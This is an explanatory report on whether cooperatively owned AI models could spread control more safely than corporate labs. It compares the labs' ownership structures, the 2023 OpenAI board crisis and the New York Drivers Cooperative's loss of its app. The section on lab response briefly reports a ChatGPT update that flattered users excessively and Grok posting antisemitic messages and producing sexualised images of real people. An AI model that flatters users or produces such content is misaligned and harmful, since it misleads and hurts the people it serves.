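# Could cooperatively owned AI models spread control more safely than corporate labs?

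## What cooperative ownership is and what it would mean for an AI model

A cooperative is an enterprise owned and governed by its members, the people or organisations that use it, work in it or supply it. Farmers run dairies this way, savers run credit unions and tenants run housing. *Building a better world* (2025), from the United Nations' Department of Economic and Social Affairs, puts the number of cooperatives at about three million and their membership at roughly a billion. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models available at the time. Whether cooperatives could own such models is a question of both money and safety. Member ownership might spread power over the models, but it might also make them easier to steal, slower to correct in an emergency or harder to hold anyone responsible for.

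People ask this question now because a small number of organisations own and control the models with frontier performance. The AI Alliance, a coalition of companies and research bodies, objects to this concentration in *Frontier · Sovereign AI*. In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Trebor Scholz and Mark Esposito make the political objection that a few companies control how AI is built and run, while the people who depend on it have no democratic say. These are advocates with alternatives to promote, but few people dispute that the concentration exists.

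Cooperators have started to organise around AI. The Platform Cooperativism Consortium, a research and advocacy network to which Scholz belongs, held a conference on cooperative AI in Istanbul in 2025 and chose Bangkok for the next one, which Co-operative News previewed in *Co-ops and their allies gather in Bangkok to shape AI* (2026). *Co-operative AI* (2026), also in Co-operative News, describes a bootcamp in Milan. The Inference Cooperative already runs a service that gives members a vote and access to models built by others, for dues that start at $5 a month (*AI, governed together*). Its founder, Schneider, explains in *From AI rabbit holes to a warm den* (2026) that he chose inference, the running of a trained model to answer a request, because its cost rises with use and it doesn't need much capital to start.

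Developers of frontier models must pay nearly all of the costs before they have any users. In *Cooperative AI?*, Scholz and Tortorici concede that the resources AI requires have in effect kept cooperatives out of the field. A researcher writing for the Platform Cooperativism Consortium (2026) also questions whether community-owned AI projects can keep their democratic values in an economy that a handful of technology companies dominate.

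### The cooperative form

The usual definition of a cooperative comes from *Cooperative identity, values & principles*, a statement that the International Cooperative Alliance, the movement's world body, adopted in 1995. It defines a cooperative as an autonomous association of people who join voluntarily to meet common needs through an enterprise they jointly own and democratically control. The statement also lists seven principles. Membership is open, without discrimination, to anyone who can use the services and will accept the duties of membership. Members control the enterprise, and in a primary cooperative (one whose members are not themselves cooperatives) each has one vote. Members usually receive a limited return, or none, on the money they put in to join. Surplus goes into developing the cooperative, to other purposes the members approve, or back to the members in proportion to their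 dealings with it. A cooperative may borrow from outsiders or sign agreements with governments, but only on terms that leave the members in control. The remaining principles concern education, cooperation among cooperatives and care for the surrounding community.

Two of these principles would cause serious difficulties for an AI model. An investor who put a billion dollars into training could expect only a modest return and no extra votes, while a company could offer better terms. Open membership is also hard to reconcile with a product that some users could turn to cyberattack. The 1995 wording does not forbid vetting, since a cooperative can ask applicants to accept responsibilities, but the default is to admit people.

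Both the membership rule and the voting rule may soon be loosened. The International Cooperative Alliance's *ICA Statement on the Cooperative Identity* (2026), a discussion draft from June, would permit reasonable membership restrictions related to the cooperative's purpose. It would also let a cooperative with distinct classes of member choose its own democratic basis for voting. An AI cooperative might well want that freedom, because equal votes seem odd when one member is a hospital chain and another is a single data labeller. The 1995 text still applies for now. Under the Alliance's *Draft Changes to Identity Statement*, a congress must recommend any change after a consultation, and a general assembly must then confirm it.

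Statisticians need a stricter rule for deciding which enterprises count as cooperatives. The *Guidelines concerning statistics of cooperatives* (2018), published by the ILO, the United Nations labour agency, set four conditions: the cooperative is formally established, its members control it with equal votes, membership is voluntary and non-restrictive, and the distribution of surplus does not directly follow the capital each member contributed. Members, who may be people or organisations, both own the cooperative and use what it provides.

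The ILO sorts cooperatives by what their members want from them. Members of a worker cooperative want work. In AI, they might be the engineers who train a model or the people who label its data. Members of a consumer or user cooperative, such as the Inference Cooperative, want the service. A producer cooperative serves members who run their own enterprises, typically small farms or workshops. The closest equivalent in AI is the data cooperative, whose members pool data and decide together who may use it and on what terms. Fink (2024) observes in *Data cooperative* that existing ones tend to be producer-owned in this sense, since the members supply the data and benefit from its trade.

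A multi-stakeholder cooperative has several classes of member. The UW Center for Cooperatives' *Multi-stakeholder cooperatives* gives the example of Meatsmith Co-op, a meat processor that producers and workers own together. The ILO adds a condition that is relevant to AI, which is that no class may hold a majority of votes on the governing body or an exclusive veto over decisions.

The choice among these forms matters more than whether a laboratory is called a cooperative. If the 3,000 employees of an AI laboratory bought it and ran it as a worker cooperative with equal votes, it could meet every principle above. But control of the model would be limited to 3,000 people with similar training and a shared interest in the laboratory's revenue, and users and bystanders would gain no say in it.

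### Four things that owning a model can mean

Ownership of a trained model can mean at least four things, and a different party can hold each. Legal title is the right to license the model, sell it or stop others from using it, under contract, trade-secret law and any copyright that applies. Voting rights let their holders decide what developers train the model to do, who may use it and when to withdraw it. Income rights are a claim to a share of what the model earns. Custody is physical and technical control of the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and of the computers they run on. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model, even if a contract forbids it.

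*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) makes similar distinctions. Its taxonomy of collectively governed AI separately records an institution's legal vehicle (a trust, cooperative, foundation or public agency), its rule for distributing benefits, and who makes its decisions. The paper also treats technical design as a means of governing. A developer who chooses between a closed online service, restricted access to the weights and a free download is making a governing decision, whether or not the people involved with the model had any part in it.

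A hypothetical case shows how title, votes, surplus and custody can be divided. A thousand hospitals form a user cooperative, pay for a model that reads scans, and run it in one company's data centre. The cooperative holds title, and the company has custody. Each hospital has one vote, but the surplus is divided by use. If the cooperative has $10 million to return at the end of the year, a hospital that sent 1% of the queries receives $100,000 and one that sent 0.01% receives $1,000. The patients have no title, vote, share of the surplus or custody. If the members vote 900 to 100 to withdraw a version that misses tumours, it stays in use until the company's engineers act on the vote. If the company cuts off the service in a billing dispute, the hospitals have a good legal case but can't use the model. If one of the company's administrators copies the weights and sells them, the buyer can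 run the model too, and the cooperative's title is of little use even though it remains valid.

Each hospital could keep its own copy of the model. The hospitals would then no longer depend on the company, but thieves could try to steal the model from any of a thousand places. Technical protections help with part of the problem. The Inference Cooperative runs some models inside encrypted enclaves, which are sealed areas of a computer, so that even its own staff cannot read what members type. This protects members' privacy but does not give them the power to keep the machines running.

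Voting rights can also be separated from legal ownership. Scholz and Tortorici, who favour cooperatives, describe how Mondragon, the Basque network of worker cooperatives, grew into a multinational with most of its workforce outside the cooperative structure. Its members own it, but those other workers have no say as members.

### Open weights, public models and shareholders

Cooperative ownership is easy to confuse with other ways of taking a model out of a few hands, most often with open weights, which a developer publishes for anyone to download. Publishing the weights lets anyone hold a copy of the model but gives them no vote over it. Yann LeCun, the AI researcher who advises the AI Alliance's project, makes this complaint: "Most of the world downloads the result. Almost no one shapes the process."

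Garrido-Merchán traces the difference between cooperative ownership and open weights to an old argument about shared land. In 1968 Garrett Hardin described a pasture open to anyone, where each herder gained by adding animals until the grass gave out. Elinor Ostrom, who won the Nobel prize in economics for this work, replied that most real shared resources are not like that. Communities with definite members and rules they made themselves have kept fisheries, forests and irrigation systems going, some of them for centuries. Open weights resemble Hardin's pasture because they have no membership and no procedure for changing the rules. Unlike grazing, a download uses nothing up, although someone still has to maintain the model. Garrido-Merchán adds that power stays just as concentrated if people reach an open model through a few firms' computers. Publishing the weights also gives up control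 that a cooperative could keep, because no vote can recall copies that strangers already hold. Fink similarly distinguishes open data, which is available to everyone, including corporations, from a data cooperative, which manages access on its members' behalf.

State ownership puts a model under public authority. Scholz and Esposito give Apertus, a language model that two Swiss federal institutes of technology developed on public infrastructure, as an example of a public alternative. Swiss residents can influence it as citizens, through the institutions that answer to them, but they are not members with a vote in it. Governments can also set up cooperatives that are cooperatives mostly in name. Scholz and Tortorici recall that under state socialism in many African countries, mandated cooperatives became instruments of state control. This is one form of capture, in which a faction, managers,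 a funder or a state controls an organization against the interests of the members it should serve.

Wide shareholding is the closest to cooperative ownership on paper, but it lets a buyer gain control by accumulating shares. If a company has 1,000 equal shareholders and one vote per share, a buyer who acquires 501 of the holdings controls it. In a cooperative of 1,000 members with one vote each, someone who supplied half the capital would still have only one vote. Shareholders also don't have to use the product, and may only want the share price to rise.

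Members of an industry consortium share the work of building a model, but not necessarily control of it. GamesBeat's *Nvidia launches Nemotron Coalition of AI labs to boost frontier models* describes a coalition whose members contribute data, evaluations and expertise to an open model trained on the chipmaker Nvidia's cloud. The AI Alliance's more ambitious Project Tapestry would have institutions and nations jointly train a frontier model while each keeps control of its data. According to the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report*, roughly 30 researchers, technical leaders and partners met in Paris in May 2026 to plan the project and produced an initial architecture. A cooperative could one day be the legal owner of this kind of shared training, but neither project is a cooperative.

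### Four tests

As of December 2026, no cooperative owns a frontier model. Cooperatives that work with AI either provide access to models made by others or build narrow tools, such as Transkribus, which reads handwriting. The evidence therefore has to come from other things that members have owned together: a ride-hailing app, pooled health data, power lines, a messaging network for banks, satellites, and a chain of shops hit by a cyberattack. None of these is a perfect comparison. For example, a thief could copy model weights overnight and run them in another country, which is impossible with a power line. Success with power lines is therefore weak evidence about whether cooperatives could keep weights secure, though it may be decent evidence about finance and voting.

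Four tests make the cases comparable with one another and with the investor-funded companies that train frontier models today.

- Dispersal of control: a body passes if no single person, company, faction or government can decide alone what the model is for, who may use it or whether it keeps running.
- Security: it passes if it protects the weights and the systems around them from theft, sabotage and unauthorised use at least as well as a corporate lab does.
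- Speed of response: it passes if named officers can restrict or shut down a dangerous model within hours, under authority that members gave them in advance, and must answer to the members afterwards.
- Accountability: it passes if anyone the model harms, member or not, can find a responsible body with the power to correct the fault and the money to pay for the damage, and if members can remove the people in charge.

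## How the corporate labs are controlled today

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI all belong to investor-funded companies, but ordinary shareholders don't control any of them. A charity appoints OpenAI's board. At Anthropic, a trust picks most of the directors, and seven founders hold a majority of the other votes. Google's two founders hold a majority of the votes in its parent company, and Elon Musk dominates SpaceX, which owns xAI.

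### Who can appoint and dismiss

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a profit-making subsidiary in 2019 to raise money for computers. In October 2025 it turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose and the interests of people affected by its conduct, as well as shareholders' returns. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares. Microsoft held about 27%, and staff and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation controls the company through a separate right to appoint and remove all its directors, so it keeps control even if new share sales dilute its 26%.

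The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in those states, negotiated conditions before they let OpenAI's restructuring go ahead. The Foundation's safety and security committee can halt the release of a model, and the company's directors must disregard shareholders' returns when they decide safety questions. At the start, though, all but one of the Foundation's directors, including chief executive Sam Altman, also sat on the company's board, so they were largely overseeing themselves. The Foundation has no members who could vote them out. The conditions also may not last. Fortune (2026) quoted one observer who would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement if its structure got in the way of a stock market listing.

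Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, and its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October for the listing, sets out five classes of shares. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) kept the same structure two days before trading began.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share in profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
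| A | Public investors and founders, among others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company that the seven founders own (the Founder LLC) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
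| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has five trustee seats, and the company's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes arrangements to insulate the trustees from any financial interest in Anthropic. The Trust was originally designed to choose one of five directors at first and a majority later, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The Trust now elects four of seven. The founders' share and the public's shares together elect the other three, according to a Reuters report in Ya Libnan, *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026). If the founders backed a candidate for one of those three seats and every public shareholder voted against, the candidate would win by 50.1% to 49.9%.

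Anthropic's seven founders decide by majority how to cast their share of the votes. If they can't reach a majority, their share is divided in the same proportions as the public's votes, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The share lapses once the number of founders in the Founder LLC has been below three for 90 days.

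On paper, the Trust could replace the people who run Anthropic, because its four directors can outvote the other three. But *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found that one of the four seats had been empty since a resignation in May, and that the chief executive broke ties on the board. In early October, a three-to-three split would therefore have given the chief executive, Dario Amodei, the deciding vote on any matter where he had no conflict of interest. The trustees also choose their own successors. They receive advance notice of some decisions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, but outsiders could not read the agreement that governs the Trust. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026) also criticized the undisclosed terms shortly before the October filing.

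The Trust's majority can also be challenged. Before the listing, a supermajority of investors could end the Trust, according to Fortune. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the new terms as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust. If he is right, the Trust can win a serious dispute only when the founders or the employees side with it.

Google DeepMind is a division of Alphabet, Google's parent, and Alphabet's management can replace the division's head. Alphabet has three classes of shares, which carry one vote, ten votes or no votes each. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, own most of the ten-vote shares and so hold slightly more than half of all votes, although their stake in the company's value is far smaller. Acting together, they can elect or remove every Alphabet director. DeepMind's leaders spent years asking for a more independent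 legal structure, and the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had turned them down.

xAI started in 2023 as a benefit corporation under Nevada law and gave up that status the next year. SpaceX bought it in February 2026. Ya Libnan notes that SpaceX's own stock market listing, in June, concentrated power with Musk, who is also its chief executive. Musk therefore sits at the top of the chain of command over xAI's models, with nothing like OpenAI's Foundation or Anthropic's Trust above him.

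### November 2023

All these arrangements assume that whoever has the legal right to dismiss a chief executive can enforce the dismissal. OpenAI's nonprofit board could not when it dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. The board had six members, including Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. Investors had no vote. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion and supplied the computers, but it had no board seat.

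On Friday 17 November the other four directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair. They said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave almost no detail. Microsoft learned of the decision just before the public did. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive, and Brockman resigned that evening. Over the weekend investors and senior staff pressed for Altman's return. The board refused, and late on Sunday it replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch.

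Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team at Microsoft. On Monday OpenAI's employees circulated a letter threatening to follow them unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned, and more than 700 of about 770 eventually signed it. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier, was among them. By late Tuesday the board had agreed to take Altman back. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board, and Microsoft later received a non-voting observer seat.

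The board had the legal authority to dismiss Altman. A law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI concluded in March 2024 that the directors had acted within their discretion, although Altman's conduct had not required his removal. The board lost because OpenAI depended on its staff and Microsoft, and both could leave. The staff knew how to build the models, and Microsoft had the computers, a licence to much of the technology and the money to hire everyone. Without them, the board would have kept legal title to the models but had little capacity to run or improve them. The staff also had money at stake, because the dismissal put in doubt an imminent sale of their shares to investors at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion.

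It is possible to read too much into these five days, because the directors had not prepared the staff or Microsoft and never gave a convincing public account of their reasons. A board that had lined up a successor and published its evidence might have won. Still, a cooperative could not count on doing better just because its members had votes. About nine in ten of OpenAI's employees signed the letter, so if OpenAI had been a worker cooperative, they could have voted to reinstate Altman. A user cooperative's board would have faced the same threat of resignations and the same dependence on a computing supplier. Anthropic's Trust would face that dependence too. Although Amazon and Google have no votes there, Anthropic needs their computers and can't easily ignore them.

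### The case for the corporate form

In a corporate lab, engineers answer to managers, managers to a chief executive, and the chief executive to a board, so someone always has the authority to withdraw a model without first holding a vote. Concentrated control may also help a lab turn down revenue. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, a model with powerful hacking abilities, and warns investors in its filing that such decisions may hurt the value of their shares, as Ya Libnan reports. If shareholders could outvote the founders, they might have objected to the restriction.

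The second advantage is money. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its listing, and SpaceX had raised $75 billion in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic's investors bought shares even though the filing disclosed that their votes would generally not affect any outcome. Limited voting power is not unusual in technology listings. Lichtenberg cites figures showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of share. Investors may therefore accept having no votes in a cooperative, but its limited return would still put them off.

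Companies also have directors who are named in public filings, owe legal duties and can be called to court. When a loose network of volunteers publishes a model, someone harmed by it may have nobody to sue. But registered cooperatives have directors too, so companies have this advantage over open-weight projects more than over cooperatives.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom builds on these strengths in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of the mental work people do. Bostrom proposes that companies develop AGI, that people and governments anywhere be able to buy shares in them, and that the host government regulate them closely. His argument is largely practical. Advanced AI may arrive before anyone could negotiate and fund a new international institution, whereas company law, stock exchanges and regulators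 already exist. Governments would not have to pay for development, and the people who run and finance the labs would have less reason to resist because they would keep their stakes.

Bostrom also sees a political advantage. A country whose citizens and pension funds own part of a foreign lab benefits if that lab succeeds. Major decisions would also need the agreement of both the company and its host government, while a state-run project would need only the government's. Because the argument is comparative, a critic would have to show that some fairer arrangement could be set up in the time available, not just that shareholding is undemocratic.

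The main objection is that shareholders' votes depend on how much money they can invest. Someone with $1 million to invest gets a thousand times the votes of someone with $1,000, and a person without savings gets none. Other critics object to rewarding founders and early investors, who they think made the world less safe by starting the AI race. Bostrom replies to both that governments can tax the gains or buy shares for their citizens. This would spread the income, but a pension fund gives a poor person only distant influence over what a model may do, and it helps only people who have one.

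Another difficulty is that open investment need not bring any influence, as Anthropic's listing showed. *Anthropic goes public* (Vonk, 2026) reports that small investors in nine European countries could take part. The European offer covered up to about 80 million shares, and European and Swiss retail investors received 9.7 million, or about 1% of all the shares sold. It is unclear whether they wanted so few or the company allotted them so few. They now own a claim on future profits, while the founders and the Trust make the decisions. Bostrom's model could require ordinary voting shares, but the labs have raised record sums without offering them.

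### Giving staff and the public a say

Some reformers would keep the company and change who takes part in running it. *Shared Code*, from the Collective Intelligence Project, a research group that works on public participation in AI, proposes seats for workers on the board and committees through which employees would share in decisions that managers now make. It models the board seats on German co-determination, which it argues encourages long-term investment. In Germany's largest companies, workers fill half the seats on the supervisory board, but they can't outvote the owners because the chair breaks ties, and shareholders can choose the chair if the two sides can't agree on one.

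*Shared Code* also cites Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company that gave its employees' shares ten times the ordinary voting power when it listed in 2021. Those votes count in board elections, whereas Anthropic's employee shares carry a vote only on limited matters. The paper acknowledges that employees may lack the information they need, and that a small group that stands to gain a lot of money can't be relied on to act for the public. The 2023 tender offer at OpenAI illustrates the second problem.

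To give people outside the company a say, the Collective Intelligence Project suggests a rotating council of experts and members of the public. A lab would refer its most contentious questions to this council, which could have binding powers, a board seat or only an advisory role. Separate evaluation juries would review test results and judge how serious a problem is when experts have no clear line between acceptable and unacceptable effects. For instance, a lab might ask a jury how much chatbot flattery is harmful.

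Two other legal devices would protect a lab's purpose from its owners. A perpetual purpose trust holds a company indefinitely for a stated aim, as with the clothing company Patagonia. A golden share gives an outside organisation the right to block specified violations of the mission. For example, a public-interest body could veto the sale of a lab's model weights but have no say in everyday decisions. *Shared Code* concedes that investors are wary of purpose trusts and that a company has to adopt one early, before powerful shareholders can object.

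These proposals would be much easier to adopt than a change of ownership, and several could work alongside the structures that OpenAI and Anthropic already have. But the people who now hold power would have to agree to them. Management can ignore an advisory council, and if the council exists only by contract, management can abolish it when the contract ends. A council with a seat on the board and a place in the company's charter would be harder to remove, but seven founders or a self-appointing board would first have to vote for it.

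### The labs on the four tests

xAI fails on dispersal of control because power over its parent is concentrated in one man. Google DeepMind also fails, because Page and Brin can control Alphabet's board whenever they agree with each other. Anthropic partly passes. Its founders and trustees can check one another, but there are at most twelve of them, and neither users nor the public choose any of them. OpenAI also partly passes, because two attorneys general can enforce conditions on a board that otherwise answers to nobody. The events of 2023 suggest that its staff and Microsoft also had an unwritten veto.

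The corporate labs have large security teams and budgets, but their security record is mixed. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and read discussions about its technology. OpenAI did not disclose the breach at the time. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and supercomputers. Neither case involved stolen model weights. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, concluded in 2024 that protecting weights from the most capable states was not yet possible and would need help from national security agencies. The labs' security therefore rates as adequate against ordinary criminals but unproven against governments.

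Corporate labs do best on speed of response. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively, and began withdrawing it three days later. When Grok, xAI's chatbot, posted antisemitic messages that July, xAI said that the faulty instructions had been live for 16 hours. But labs do not always use their power to act quickly. In the winter of 2025–26 people used Grok for weeks to make sexualised images of real women and children before xAI blocked this. The labs do less well on accountability for their responses, because their officers report to boards that they sit on or helped to choose.

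People affected by the labs' models can seek compensation for harm, but they can't remove the people who run the labs because they have no vote. An injured person can find a lab and sue it, as the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after long exchanges with ChatGPT, did with OpenAI in 2025. The labs can also afford to pay. Meta, another company with a controlling founder, agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion over children's safety, according to Ya Libnan, after resisting shareholder activists on the issue for years. No shareholder vote had been able to force an earlier correction. Public benefit status adds little for outsiders because Delaware law lets only shareholders sue a company for failing to balance its duties. In a listed company, they must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, $2 million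 buys about 24,000 shares.

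## The Drivers Cooperative in New York and the loss of its app

The Drivers Cooperative is a ride-hailing company in New York City whose drivers elect its board, a power that almost nobody outside a small circle has at a corporate lab. It is a platform cooperative, a business that runs through an app or website that its members own or are meant to own. But less than three years after its public launch in May 2021, its drivers were getting their trips through another firm's software. Meanwhile, engineers at a separate company were repairing the cooperative's app and offering it to drivers in other cities.

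The fullest account is *The Blown Head Gasket Effect* (Tortorici, 2026). Tortorici did fieldwork in New York from April to July 2024, held 16 interviews, sat in on members' meetings and read bylaws, financial statements, letters and internal chats. He studied only one cooperative, and he reached it during a crisis, when people were reluctant to talk. Four of his interviewees are listed simply as drivers, and none as an engineer. The engineers' side comes mainly from *The Rise and Fall of NYC’s Driver-Owned Ride-Share* (Khafagy, 2024), for which Khafagy spoke to ten current and former workers, including the cooperative's first chief technologist.

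### Votes, money and the reason for an app

The cooperative grew out of a class on worker ownership that Erik Forman, a labour organiser and licensed driver, ran for Uber drivers in 2019. Forman became the cooperative's first president. His co-founders were Ken Lewis, who drove for a living, and Alissa Orlando, a former Uber manager.

Under its bylaws of February 2022, the Drivers Cooperative was a multi-stakeholder cooperative, with drivers as the largest group. Members elected the board at a general meeting. Staff had two seats, riders had a consultative role, and the board could include outside experts. Drivers also elected a separate Driver Board. According to Khafagy, the Driver Board certified new members and disciplined existing ones but could only advise on money. Several drivers objected to the bylaws because they thought a drivers' cooperative should leave power mainly with drivers.

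Foundations that support cooperatives put in about $300,000, and a crowdfunding campaign raised $1.6 million. Khafagy puts the total from all sources at $3 million. In 2022, the cooperative's first full year, drivers completed 165,000 trips and revenue reached $6.1 million. But around 85% of revenue went to the drivers, according to *Materialization*, Forman's own account of the first five years. If that share held in 2022, about $900,000 was left for everything else. The cooperative spent $600,000 on its app that year, mostly from grants.

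The cooperative wanted its own app partly because of an optional pay scheme, which guaranteed drivers $30 an hour if they attempted every trip on their route and reached the first one on time. When fares fell short, the cooperative would make up the difference, so it had to know how long each driver had worked. The dispatch software it rented, Limosys, recorded trips but not hours, so drivers phoned in their hours and staff tracked them on spreadsheets. Steven Suway, a data engineer, told Khafagy he had warned Forman in 2021 that the guarantee couldn't work at scale with such data.

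An app that competed with Uber's would also have to match riders with nearby drivers in real time, track both, plan routes and be easy to use. Forman later admitted that this was much harder than he had expected.

### How the cooperative and its app came apart

The technology team rebelled first. Jason Prado, the chief technologist, described 16-hour days and constant last-minute demands from Forman. In the summer of 2022 his team asked the board to remove Forman and Lewis, and quit when it didn't. Khafagy says 11 people resigned, while Forman says nine did.

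By December 2023, engineering and maintenance for the app cost nearly $50,000 a month. That was about as much as the cooperative had left after paying drivers, so nothing remained for dispatchers or accounts. An engineer in New York charged $150 to $200 an hour, so $50,000 a month paid for the equivalent of about two full-time engineers. An hour of an engineer's time cost as much as roughly four to ten hours of driving, since drivers earned $20 to $40 an hour.

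Drivers might have tolerated the expense if the software had worked. By then the cooperative relied on Access-A-Ride, a public service that subcontracts trips for people with disabilities. The app couldn't handle shared rides or verify that a driver had finished a job, so the brokers who passed these trips to the cooperative could withhold payment. Drivers lost work because of bugs and blamed the engineers and managers. They also complained that the engineers were paid above the market rate, while the engineers complained about their workload.

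In May 2023, 16 members of the Driver Board declared in a letter that they had no confidence in Forman. They accused him of spending $2.4 million in loans and $800,000 in grants without oversight. The letter was not binding, and the bylaws had not required Forman to consult them. Members elected a new main board in June, but Tortorici found it largely inactive. Forman left the board at the end of October.

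In December the new president and vice-president declared a 90-day state of emergency and extended their own terms by three years. Members had not granted them these powers in advance, and Khafagy found nothing in the bylaws that allowed the officers to take them. A Driver Board member called it a coup. The next election took place in September 2024, about six months after the 90 days had run out.

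The cooperative and the app had separated by then. The cooperative stopped paying for a Google service that the app needed, and the app didn't work when Tortorici tried to book a ride from the airport in April 2024. Forman and a group of engineers kept developing the code through a new company and fixed many of the bugs. In The Workers Lab's *Innovator Update*, Forman describes building an organisation called Driver Systems with the engineers who had made the platform.

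Apple's app store shows a similar shift. It lists The Drivers Cooperative as the provider of *Co-op Ride*, the earlier app for New York riders, and the new company, Driver Systems, as the seller of *CO-OP Driver*, a later app for drivers. These listings don't establish who legally owned the code. Tortorici describes the app as a digital commons, open to other cooperatives, until at least April 2025, but states that the engineers controlled the code and the systems it ran on.

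The drivers went back to Limosys. By the summer of 2024, three overworked full-time staff and a few volunteers were running the cooperative. It had publicised recruiting 12,000 drivers, but fewer than 50 worked for it full time and about 50 more part time or occasionally.

### What drivers gained and whom they blamed

The cooperative survived. It told Khafagy that between February 2022 and November 2023 it had paid drivers about $9 million for trips and $225,000 to top up their hourly pay. Some drivers told Tortorici that their earnings had improved. Eleazar Becerra, a driver who also recruited for the cooperative, told Khafagy that drivers made only $15 or $16 an hour after expenses, though he had no payslips to prove it. Both accounts may be right, because Forman estimates that vehicle costs take half of what New York's ride-hailing drivers earn, which would reduce the guaranteed $30 an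 hour to $15.

Forman also says that without the cooperative, New York's state senate would not have taken up a bill in May 2024 to help drivers switch to electric vehicles. The bill was still at an early stage. High Country News reports a more concrete result in Colorado, where a sister cooperative persuaded the state to let it pay $16,000 a year for its permit instead of $111,250.

People who were involved disagree about why the New York cooperative shrank. Tortorici stresses the cost of building a competitive app with little capital in one of the world's most expensive labour markets. He says trust between drivers and engineers broke down under pressure, and compares this to a blown head gasket. He adds that leaders' goals included racial justice and climate action while many drivers mainly wanted better pay, and that democratic decisions were slow for a fast-moving market. He doesn't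 claim to know whether outside pressure or internal mistakes mattered more.

Most of the people Khafagy interviewed blamed Forman's management. Forman told him that the real conflict was about class and race, because the mostly white-collar technology staff refused to answer to working-class drivers. In his later essay, Forman is more critical of his own side and concludes that "we are in fact our own worst enemies". Other members blamed the bylaws.

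Drivers and engineers wanted different things from the budget, but the conflict was not only between them. The first technology team and the Driver Board each demanded that Forman leave, and the engineers who ended up with the code were working with him. The drivers lost the app not just to engineers but also to their own former president, whom they had struggled to hold to account while he was in office.

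An investor-owned newcomer with $2 million or $3 million might well have failed against Uber too. Tortorici (2025) points out in *Mapping Platform Cooperatives* that Uber took 14 years to become profitable. Uber also had investors willing to cover its losses.

### Could the same thing happen to an AI cooperative?

The New York case suggests that members can own an enterprise and still lose its main asset, without a break-in or a lawsuit, to the people with the skill to run it. The engineers had the code and knew how to repair it, while the drivers couldn't do the work themselves or afford to hire others. OpenAI's staff had similar power over its board in 2023, when nearly all of them threatened to leave.

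One objection is that the cooperative gave up the app at least as much as it lost it. The app was draining its money, so the cooperative stopped paying the bills. Tortorici reports that the cooperative had reconnected with the app by September 2025, which would be surprising if the engineers had simply seized it. With more money and its own copy of the code, the cooperative could have hired a second team.

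The Drivers Cooperative Colorado partly tests whether better organisation would have been enough. It learned from New York's mistakes, drafted its bylaws more carefully and had the support of a nonprofit that helps set up employee-owned businesses. It launched in September 2024 with a version of the New York technology, and the copyright notice on *CO-OP Colorado* names Driver Systems. Technical faults forced the cooperative to suspend service the following April, according to Denver7's *Drivers Cooperative Colorado relaunches with new app and expanded services*. It returned in July with software from TADA, a ride-hailing company in Singapore.

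The Colorado cooperative stayed together but now rents its most important tool, the app. Westword's *Driver-Owned Ridershare App Relaunches With Improved Service, Same Benefits for Drivers* reports that the drivers own the business but TADA owns the technology. Riders pay 60 cents a trip towards the software. Denverite reports roughly 1,200 drivers and 2,000 rides a month, and describes the platform as the drivers' own, although by Westword's account they don't own the app.

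A taxi cooperative can tolerate renting its app, because the drivers still set their commission and keep the profits. But renting would defeat the purpose of a cooperative that set out to own a frontier model. Its members could vote on which corporate lab to rent from but not on how that lab trained the model, so control would be no more dispersed than before.

Members of a cooperative that owned a trained model would be less exposed to a walkout in one respect, because a model keeps working without further training, while a ride-hailing app needs constant repair. If its researchers left, a cooperative that held the weights and had enough computers could keep running its current version with a small technical staff. But it would struggle to train a successor and might be unable to diagnose and correct a dangerous fault, so the researchers would have the most power over the cooperative when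 it needed to act quickly.

Much also depends on who the members are. New York's drivers saw engineers' pay as money taken from their own wages. A cooperative of people who label data for AI would have the same problem, but a cooperative of large hospitals or banks could pay market salaries without much resentment. Any cooperative could require engineers to assign it the rights to their work, keep control of the code and access keys, and pay a second team to learn the system. Making engineers members might give them a reason to stay, but it wouldn't guarantee that they do. Staff in New York had two seats on the board, and the technology team still walked out.

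### Stocksy, Subvert and the cooperatives that closed

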